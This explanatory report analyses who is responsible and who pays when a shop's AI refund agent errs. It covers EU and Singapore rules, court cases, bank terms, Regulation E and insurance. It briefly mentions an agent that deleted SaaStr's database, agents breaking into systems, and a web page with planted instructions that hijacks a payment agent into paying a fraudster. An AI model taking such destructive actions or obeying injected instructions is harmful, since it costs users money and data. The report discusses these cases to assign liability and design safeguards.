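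Replacing names with codes doesn't take the data outside the law either. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymity, published in July 2026, whether data is anonymous depends partly on whether a record singles out one person, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*. A record of a blue kettle delivered to a small village on a certain day might do that without a name. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that if the shop can still identify the customer, the draft also treats the coded data as personal data for the shop's processors. The article describes this as hard to follow, because the same file could be anonymous for an independent company. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a model provider couldn't rely on a contract clause allowing it to reuse "anonymised" conversations that the shop can still trace to customers.

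If the shop runs the model on its own computers, no outside model provider handles the data. The AEPD notes that an agent that runs entirely locally raises no further question about outside companies' roles. The shop would then have to secure and maintain the system itself, and a model small enough for its machines might make more mistakes. A cheaper option is to have a small local model read each complaint and fill in a form with the item and the type of fault, then send only the form to a larger outside model. The payment service still receives the amount and the original payment reference because it needs them to issue the refund.

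## Which company in the chain must do what?

Five companies have a part in each of the shop's refunds: the model provider, the agent builder, the shop, the payment service and the supplier of the shop's order system. The order system's supplier provides both a tool (the order look-up) and the data in each record. A customer who gets the wrong refund will complain to the shop, which usually can't see inside the model that made the mistake.

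### What each company can see, change and test

| | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each call, as far as its contract allows, but not whether the refund was right | The model, and how long old versions stay available | The model, on general tasks |
| Agent builder | Its own instructions and tool descriptions, and its clients' logs if it runs the scaffold | The scaffold and usually the model version | The whole agent, on an invented shop |
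| Order-system supplier | Each look-up and the record it returned | Data formats and error messages | Its own system |
| Shop | Orders, complaints, refunds and the agent's replies | The refund policy, the limits, and whether the agent runs at all | The whole agent, on its own past requests |
| Payment service | Amounts, cards and repeated refunds | Its own limits and checks | Its own system |
| Customer | Her order and the agent's reply | Only what she writes | Nothing |

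It seems fair to expect each company to take responsibility for what it can see and change, and to tell the next company what it can't find out for itself. The model provider hasn't read a shop's refund policy, so it can't promise that the shop's agent will handle refunds correctly. But it can test the model, publish the weaknesses it finds, and give notice before it withdraws a version.

The agent builder has more responsibility because it can run the whole agent before any shop uses it. It should describe each tool precisely, retest the agent after every change and let the shop see the logs. The order-system supplier should give its clients clear, stable data formats, and the payment service should refuse duplicate refunds. Neither can judge a customer's complaint, such as a claim that a kettle arrived cracked.

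The shop knows more than the other companies about the consequences of the agent's actions, though it knows the least about the model. Only the shop can compare a refund with its own policy, and it can stop the agent at any time. It should therefore set the agent's limits, test it on requests the shop receives, and correct any mistakes that affect the customer. The customer's only duty is to give the shop an honest account of what happened.

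Model providers have the most expertise, and a fault in one model can reach thousands of shops at once. Staufer and colleagues warn that the industry's dependence on three model families creates single points of failure. That is a good reason to demand more testing and longer notice from model providers, but they still don't know the shop's policy.

Responsibilities are easier to divide when one company does several of the jobs. OpenAI, for example, makes both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. But Staufer and colleagues note that every company has limited control over the outside tools its agent uses.

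### A date read the wrong way round

Suppose the shop's order system writes dates with the day first, so 10/08/2026 means 10 August. The agent builder's description of the look-up tool mentions a "delivery date" but not its format. The current model happens to read the dates correctly, but on 19 November the model provider replaces it with a newer version that reads them with the month first.

The shop refunds faulty items for 90 days after delivery. On 20 November a customer asks for a refund on a toaster that arrived on 10 August, 102 days earlier. The agent reads the date as 8 October, 43 days earlier, and refunds her. The shop's fixed rules check the amount, the item and the card, but not the date. The payment service receives a valid request for a real order.

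The same mistake also leads the agent to propose refusing refunds that the shop owes. For example, an order that arrived on 5 October now appears to have arrived on 10 May. This affects orders delivered in the first eight days of September, October and November, or 24 of the 90 days. If claims are spread evenly, the agent would wrongly propose to refuse about a quarter of the shop's 2,000 monthly refunds, or about 17 a day. Staff who review every refusal normally see about seven a day, so they would probably notice within a day or two.

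The wrong payments are rarer and much harder to spot. If most of the shop's usual 200 refusals a month concern orders past the limit, about a tenth of them, or 20 a month, would become refunds. At $50 each, these refunds would cost $1,000 a month, far too little to trigger the daily limit, and customers rarely complain about getting money back.

Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems into four levels:

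- **Technical component:** one part gives a wrong result. Here, the model misread a date.
- **Operational loop:** the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or carries on when it should stop. Here, it paid without confirming how old the order was.
- **Agentic conduct:** the agent's actions go beyond what it has permission to do. Here, it refunded orders that the shop's policy excludes.
- **Network and governance:** the way that agents or organisations work together lets a failure through. Here, the model changed and nobody retested the agent.

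Placing the missing retest at the governance level takes some interpretation, because most of Pan and colleagues' examples at that level involve groups of agents. But they also place weak oversight of a test environment there, which is a similar lapse.

A serious incident can span all four levels, and each level needs its own fix. Retraining the model would correct the misreading, but the next update could bring it back. A rule in the payment software that calculates each order's age would stop the wrong refunds whichever model the agent used. The levels are less useful for assigning blame, because one company can be at fault on several of them. Here the builder left out the date format, built no check on the order's age and let the model change without a test.

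| | Could have prevented it | Could have detected it | Could have undone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Partly, by announcing the change and keeping the old version available | Hardly, since the refund requests looked normal | By restoring the old version |
| Agent builder | By stating the date format, or by retesting before the switch | By noticing refusals rise at several clients at once | By going back to the old version, if it was still available |
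| Order-system supplier | By writing dates as 2026-08-10 | No, since it returned the right data | No |
| Shop | By having software work out each order's age | By asking why refusals had more than tripled | By paying the customers it owed and cancelling refunds not yet sent |
| Payment service | No | No | Only for refunds still in the queue |
| Customer | No | If the agent refused her | By returning the money |

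The builder could have prevented the failure most easily, probably with one line in the tool description. The shop is the next most responsible, because it wrote a 90-day policy and left the model to enforce it. But if the model provider changed the model without notice, it deserves much more of the blame, because the builder had no reason to retest that day. Even with notice, some shops couldn't have kept the old model. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, chooses the model automatically.

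### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. In the shop's chain, the agent builder is normally the provider and the shop is the deployer. A shop that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer. These roles are separate from the controller and processor roles in data protection law.

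Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. One way an agent becomes high-risk is by doing a job on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions credit assessment and law enforcement.

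The list includes sorting the shop's job applications, and deciding which customers may pay in instalments if the agent assesses their credit. It does not include paying refunds for kettles. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, such as spotting duplicate applications, unless the system profiles people.

An agent also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a gas boiler, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, excludes AI that only provides user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that explains a boiler's timer would be exempt, but one that decides whether to relight the burner after a fault would not.

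Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider has to manage the risks, test for accuracy and robustness, write the technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and carry out or obtain an assessment of whether the system complies. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the deployer sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider.

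### How a shop can become a provider

A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial change to a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In the first case, a contract can divide the work differently. A change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance.

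The new purpose is the easiest of these to trigger by accident. Suppose the builder sells its agent for answering questions and paying refunds, and the shop also instructs it to decide who may pay in instalments. The shop is now the provider of a credit-assessment system, even though no code has changed. Changing the model could have a similar effect. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of the 30 products let customers choose among several companies' models. A shop that switched the model in an agent that sorts job applications might be making a substantial change.

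The original provider then has to help the new one. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so builders have a strong reason to add that restriction to their terms. It seems fair that a builder shouldn't have to support uses it ruled out, but a shop that overlooks the restriction could take on all the duties without getting any of the documents.

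The provider of a high-risk system and each company whose model, tools or services it uses must have a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and help the provider will receive. This doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, but it does apply to makers of open-source general-purpose models. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

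### What applies now and what applies later

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

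An agent already on the market before the relevant date is generally subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, which could matter a lot for agents whose models change several times a year.

Some duties already apply to the refund desk. Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The amendment kept the starting date for the transparency rules at 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee a particular level of it. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

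None of these rules settles who should have retested the agent after the model changed. That depends on the companies' contracts, which also largely determine who compensates whom.

### Singapore's framework and suppliers' terms

Singapore has no equivalent list of risky uses for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, including to handle refunds. The current version, 1.5, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the guidance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

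IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain much like the shop's, with model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. Under the framework, the deployer remains accountable for the agent's actions and should settle other obligations by contract, including security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent is worth the risk.

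A deployer whose supplier is opaque should ask what the agent can do and how it handles data. It should also look for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool call. If the supplier can't offer these, IMDA suggests choosing another supplier, building the agent in-house or giving it a smaller job.

IMDA also recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a review. A shop that had included new model versions, and whose builder had told it about the update, would have had a good chance of catching the date problem. At PwC Singapore, one of the framework's case studies, the internal team that built the report-writing agents watches for model changes and manages the updates, so the staff who use the agents don't have to.

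Another case study covers the drug company MSD, which uses agents built into other companies' software. By default, MSD restricts each agent to the product it came with, because the vendor will have tested it there but may not have tested actions that reach into other systems. The shop could likewise keep an agent in its marketing software out of the order records.

The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but elsewhere describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. The shop's $200 limit fits the second description better.

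Suppliers' terms also tend to leave work to the deployer. Staufer and colleagues group AgentKit, an agent-building platform sold by the model provider OpenAI, with platforms from Salesforce and Zapier that generally offer guardrails as optional extras and publish little about built-in protections. Business platforms also generally leave the customer's company to tell people they are talking to an AI. In the EU, a contract can assign that work to the shop, but it can't cancel a duty that the law puts on the provider.

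The EU will make suppliers cooperate only when the agent is high-risk, while Singapore's guidance covers every agent but can't compel a supplier to answer the deployer's questions.

### Checking a supplier that publishes little

Most agent suppliers publish very little that a deployer could check. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only 4 of 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that make their own models, and none is a business platform that a shop would use to build a refund desk. The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

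Business platforms did worst, with 66% of the safety details the researchers looked for missing, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

These figures don't show that the companies skipped the tests. The index counts only public information up to the end of 2025, mostly in English and Mandarin, and some suppliers may show their results to clients in confidence. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so a company that specializes in customer service agents might publish more.

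A shop can't fill the gap by reading the model's safety report, because no report on the new model would have covered the shop's date format. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone can give buyers false assurance.

Before signing, the shop should ask the builder which model version the agent runs on, how much notice the shop will get before the model changes, which failures the builder already knows about, and whether the shop can see the logs. A large retailer can write the answers into its contract, but a corner shop will probably have to accept the standard terms. If those terms don't cover model changes, it would be wise not to let the agent handle refunds, or to set a much lower refund limit.

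Even a small shop can run its own test if the builder gives it a copy of the agent. It could replay 300 past requests whose correct outcomes it knows, with the agent's clock set to the day of each request so that old orders don't all look too late for a refund. About 60 of the requests would deserve a refund, and if the agent read the dates the wrong way round, it would propose to refuse about 15 of those.

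## Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Because of the misread delivery dates, some customers would lose refunds the shop owed them, and the shop would pay refunds it didn't owe. The customers would have a much easier claim than the shop, because courts so far have been unwilling to treat a company's AI as a separate party.

### The company that runs the agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him to buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

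In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline carelessly gave him wrong information and he lost money by relying on it. It awarded him C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

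The ruling binds no other court, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But a company that must pay for its chatbot's wrong answer will struggle to avoid paying when its agent takes a wrong action. If the shop's agent promises a customer a replacement kettle, the shop should expect to supply one or pay for it.

California has a related law, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to every company in the shop's chain, but it doesn't make any of them liable. The customer still has to prove her case, and a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault lies with others. The shop may therefore argue that the agent builder left out the date format, but not that nobody is to blame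 because the model made the decision.

Sometimes a supplier faces the claim directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose software employers had used to screen him, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. The judge decided only that the claim was arguable, but the builder of an AI agent that decides who may pay in instalments could face a similar claim.

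The shop's contracts determine who bears its own losses, and they tend to favour the supplier. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Software contracts also commonly cap what a supplier owes at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the shop pays its builder $500 a month, such a cap would be $6,000, so a $50,000 data leak would leave the shop $44,000 short even if the builder admitted fault. The $1,000 a month in refunds paid on misread dates would fit under the cap, but a lawyer's letter would cost nearly as much.

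A bill in the US Senate could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack other systems, according to Dickinson Wright. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It responds to several break-ins by AI agents this year and would do little for a customer with a faulty product.

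### Europe's rules for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. This applies whether the software runs on the buyer's computer or as an online service, but not to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

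Under the directive, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer of an agent is normally its builder, but the model provider can also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

Few people could prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the court can also presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company may rebut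 these presumptions.

Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer who got a small shock that she may give the kettle away. She gives it to her brother, who gets a much worse shock and ends up in hospital. He can claim against the kettle's manufacturer. He could also argue that an agent that misses a report of an electric shock is itself defective, and ask the court to order the builder to produce its test results. The builder's contract with the shop doesn't protect the builder from his claim, because companies can't exclude this liability by agreement.

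However, most of what can go wrong at a refund desk falls outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop can't. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so neither a wrongly refused $64 refund nor an overpaid one would qualify. SaaStr, the company whose database Replit's agent deleted, couldn't claim either, both because it is a company and because the data was for business. A leaked home address isn't enough by itself, though the GDPR gives the victim a separate right to compensation.

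An agent that the shop installed in November stays under the old rules until somebody changes it substantially. The directive treats a substantial change through a software update as a new release, so an agent that gets a new model every few months may soon fall under the new rules.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of the gap by making it easier to prove fault in ordinary claims over AI, including some for financial loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the product rules were enough, and that another layer would add cost and confusion. Consumer groups and some members of the European Parliament replied that people harmed by AI would face different rules in each of 27 countries, and that discrimination and financial loss would remain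 hard to prove. Whether to try again is still disputed. Opponents are right that the new product rules have yet to have their first case, but those rules won't help someone whose only loss is money.

National governments are acting separately. Italy's 2025 AI law required the government to write rules on the burden of proof when AI does harm, and Decree 160/2026 has since changed the country's liability rules. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025 and published a proposal in October 2026. Only Parliament can change the Act, so for now a British customer injured by an agent's mistake would do better to argue that the shop was negligent.

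### When the customer brings the agent

The rules are harder to apply when the agent belongs to the customer. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and buy things. Between October and December the largest US banks changed their terms or practices to deal with agents that log in to customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, said of the change on an October earnings call, "There's a liability transfer," according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

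| Bank | May an outside agent log in with the customer's password? | Who answers for what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, if she shares her login anyway |
| Citi | No, by its public statement; its agreement only warns against it | The customer, even if the password later leaks |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank may block it | The customer |
| Bank of America | It tells customers never to share a password | The customer |
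| PNC | No transactions unless the bank permits them | The customer |

Citi's statement on outside agents is stricter than its customer agreement. National Law Review (2026) quotes a statement of 16 October that the bank does not permit outside agents to log in or transact. In its *User Agreement*, updated in November, Citi (2026) only cautions customers against using such agents and reserves the right to cut them off. A separate clause forbids customers to give their password to "any other person", which may or may not include software.

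Under its liability terms, if a customer gives an agent access to her account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her, including errors and actions beyond her instructions. The same applies if the password she gave the agent leaks to someone else. Citi also disclaims any duty to check whether the agent had her permission. Its definition of an agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action, which seems to cover a budgeting app that pays the gas bill on a fixed date. The terms exempt Citi's own AI tools.

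Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) reserves the bank's right to treat a request from an agent as if it came from the customer. This extends a rule that already applied to people. The May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use their account, even ones they "did not want or intend". The bank lets customers limit what an appointed person can do, for example by granting view-only access, but an agent with the customer's own password can do whatever the customer can.

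Reports differ on when JPMorgan's new agreement takes effect. More gives 27 October, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027 for the version that makes customers responsible for their agents. The ban is already in force. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that agents such as Muse can read some account data but can't send money or pay bills.

### What Regulation E protects

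The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, limits what US consumers lose to unauthorised transfers from their accounts, and no contract can waive these rights. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the cap is usually $500, and there is no cap on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the theft.

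The caps apply only to "unauthorised" transfers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card or password, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them.

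If an agent is like the co-worker, the banks' new terms mostly restate existing law on simple mistakes. The law firm Goodwin takes this view in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* and calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled".

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an agent isn't one. A customer could therefore argue that the exclusion for people she gave her password to doesn't cover software. This argument would probably fail, because the protection applies only if a person other than the consumer started the transfer. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can reply that she made the transfer herself, with a tool. If she answers that the agent's maker is the other person, then she gave her password to the maker and the exclusion applies again.

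The banks' case is weaker when a thief is involved. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorised when a hacker steals a consumer's login from a legitimate company she shared it with and uses it to move her money. Carelessness by the consumer doesn't raise her liability. Citi's clause on leaked passwords conflicts with these answers. The agreement makes an exception for applicable law, but attaches it to the sentence about agents' errors, not the one about leaks. The bureau's answers are guidance, which a court could reject, but they closely follow the regulation's commentary.

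Regulation E also requires a bank to investigate promptly when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. If Citi relied on its disclaimer to turn her away without investigating, it would very likely be breaking the law. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* makes the general point that a warning in a contract doesn't settle who is responsible for every loss.

### Rent for the wrong landlord

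Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also has an agent that pays her household bills, using her bank password. She tells it to send $1,200 in rent to M. Patel. Her payee list has two M. Patels, and the agent pays her former dog walker instead of her landlord.

Under Citi's or Wells Fargo's terms, the customer authorised the transfer. Regulation E leads to the same result, because she gave the agent her password and it did more than she asked. At JPMorgan, the agent should not have gained access, but if it did, the bank would treat its instruction as hers. Her bank may ask the receiving bank to return the money but doesn't have to refund her.

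The law generally requires people to return money they received by mistake, so the dog walker isn't entitled to keep the rent. Getting it back from him is her best hope, provided he is honest and hasn't spent it.

Next she turns to the company that made the agent. If the agent is Muse, Meta offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim. Cybernews, writing about the agent's shopping, describes this as covering damage, loss, price drops and other issues, so rent sent to the wrong man doesn't fit easily. Even if Meta accepted it as one of the "other issues", she would still be $200 short.

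She could also sue the maker for breaking its contract or for exceeding the authority she gave it. Goodwin considers this dispute the open question. The result would depend heavily on the maker's terms and on whether she can prove what she asked for. A record of what she delegated, naming the payee and the amount, would make her case much easier.

Small changes to the story move the loss to someone else.

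| What happened | Under Citi's terms | Under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked the wrong payee | She authorised it | She is liable |
| She told the bank to stop accepting the agent, and it paid again | The AI clause makes no exception | Unauthorised, so the caps apply |
| A hacker stole her password from the agent's maker | She authorised it | Unauthorised, on the CFPB's reading |
| A web page with planted instructions made the agent pay a fraudster | She authorised it | Disputed |

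The lawsuits will probably come from the case in the last row. The customer can argue that the fraudster started the transfer, that she gave him no password or permission, and that she gained nothing. The bank can argue that her own agent made the payment and that he never had her password. Both have a reasonable reading of the regulation, which was not written with hijacked software in mind. Lawyers quoted in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

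A customer should tell her bank as soon as she stops trusting an agent, because disconnecting it in the agent's own app may not count as telling the bank. National Law Review advises banks to be ready to record which agent the customer means and reset her credentials when she calls.

Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. If the shop gives an agent access to its business account to pay suppliers, state commercial law applies instead. Goodwin explains that when a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A small business therefore has less protection against unauthorised payments than its owner has on a personal account.

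### The same mistake on a credit card

Credit cards protect the customer more and the merchant less. Suppose a customer asks her agent for one $64 kettle and it orders two. US law treats a card payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's behaviour could reasonably lead others to believe that whoever made the payment had permission. That arguably covers an agent with her card number. But she can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds.

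The shop would then lose $64 and perhaps the kettle. To resist a claim that the purchase was unauthorised, it has to show that the cardholder approved it. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* asks how a merchant can do this when software placed the order, and predicts that many merchants will simply block agents. A mandate signed by the customer would provide this proof for any shop that accepts one. Visa requires companies that let agents pay to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. A platform that follows these rules can still face a claim from its own customer.

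Retailers have also begun to protect themselves in their terms. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. The kettle shop could copy that clause. It would help in a dispute with a customer, but probably not with a card company, which applies its own rules.

### Why banks want agents out

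The banks' security case is strong. Borrowed logins cause banks the same trouble they caused United Airlines. National Law Review adds that such logins defeat multi-factor authentication by design, and that criminals already run phishing campaigns with fake agents. A bank that had to refund every agent's mistake would in effect insure products it hadn't chosen or tested. A different company holds the customer's instructions to the agent, and the bank would have trouble telling real mistakes from purchases that customers regret and blame on the agent.

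Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from customers' money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year in interest compared with $330 to $500. Most people never bother to switch, but an agent would do it overnight. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

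Caution and a wish to keep deposits would lead banks to much the same behaviour, so it's hard to tell which motive is behind their limits on agents. Security alone would justify a ban on shared passwords, but it doesn't obviously justify refusing agents a safer way in, such as a revocable token that lets an agent pay one bill up to a fixed amount. So far the big banks mostly let agents read data but not move money, and JPMorgan has given no timeline for more. Charles Schwab, a broker that blocks 10 to 20 unauthorised attempts by agents to move money each week, is building a connection with the same restriction.

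David Sacks, a technology investor quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He points to American Express, where Muse users can set up, limit and end the connection. Yet he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and would be careful about agents that can move money with a user's password. The two sides are closer on safety than their public quarrel suggests, and differ more over who should control the connection and what it should cost.

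The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering its 2024 open-banking rule, which would have made banks share customers' data, free of charge, with companies the customers chose. A court has blocked enforcement of the rule. The bureau's review includes whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. If agents qualify, banks may find it harder to deny them access.

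### What agent makers promise

Companies differ in how much of the loss they accept. Robinhood, a trading app, keeps the money its customers' agents can use in a separate account, with firm spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that under Robinhood's terms, the customer still assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Meta promises to pay for some losses, up to a limit per claim.

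There is a good argument for making the agent's maker pay. The bank sees the payment but not the request behind it, and the customer can't inspect the agent. The maker can see the request and inspect the agent, and only the maker can fix the fault. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that a New York enforcement attorney similarly warned that terms of service might not fully shield makers and that consumers might try product liability claims. No court has yet tested such a claim over a mistaken transfer.

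Whether a maker can afford to promise to cover users' losses depends on how reliable its agent is. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a month for each user, and a wrong payment costs $200 on average. If it gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, full cover would cost the maker $4 per user each month, which is a lot for a free service, but at 1 in 100,000 it would cost 4 cents. A generous guarantee is therefore some evidence that the maker trusts its agent, and is more useful to a buyer than an advertised reliability figure. The evidence is weaker if the maker caps the payout or excludes the most likely mistakes.

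Customers who know that Meta will pay under its guarantee may also write vaguer instructions and check less, and some will claim for mistakes that never happened. Makers can discourage this with a small excess on each claim, as car insurers do, or by covering only payments that the agent showed to the customer first.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, but less of it by default than a year ago. Most older business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer might pay for an agent's mistake because nothing excluded it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. With the broadest of these exclusions, the shop would have no cover if the agent's email about the faulty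 kettle led to the brother's injury.

Some insurers have gone further, including W. R. Berkley, which drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that covers any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could defeat a claim even if the agent only drafted a letter. Insurers reason that one faulty model can cause thousands of losses on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

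Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when someone sues over an AI tool's mistakes. It pays only if the tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, so it doesn't cover an agent that was just as unreliable when assessed. Some insurers also ask for a certificate before selling cover.

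A policy like that would cover the shop better for the misread dates than for everyday errors. Suppose the insurer assessed the agent at 1 wrong result in 100 requests. If nobody caught the new model's mistakes, about 500 customers a month would wrongly lose refunds, and the failure rate would rise to about 6 in 100. Lawsuits from those customers would probably qualify. The policy would not cover the $6,000 a month that the agent's ordinary mistakes cost or the refunds the shop overpaid, since nobody sues over those.

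Insurance makes sense for rare, large losses, such as the shop's $50,000 data leak. If leaks happened every month, an insurer would have to charge at least $50,000 a month to stay in business. If the shop's controls cut them to about one every eight years, the expected loss would fall to about $500 a month, and a somewhat higher premium would be reasonable for a business that couldn't survive a $50,000 loss. The shop already has other policies, covering cyber-attacks and injuries to customers, and it should check each one for a new clause about AI at the next renewal.

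## Can an agent be certified, and what does a certificate show?

A small shop can't look inside its supplier's agent and may lack the staff to test it thoroughly, so it may ask the agent builder for a certificate. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a set of requirements. Builders can now buy several such statements, along with some documents that look like certificates but aren't. The shop would not have learned from most of them that its agent was misreading delivery dates.

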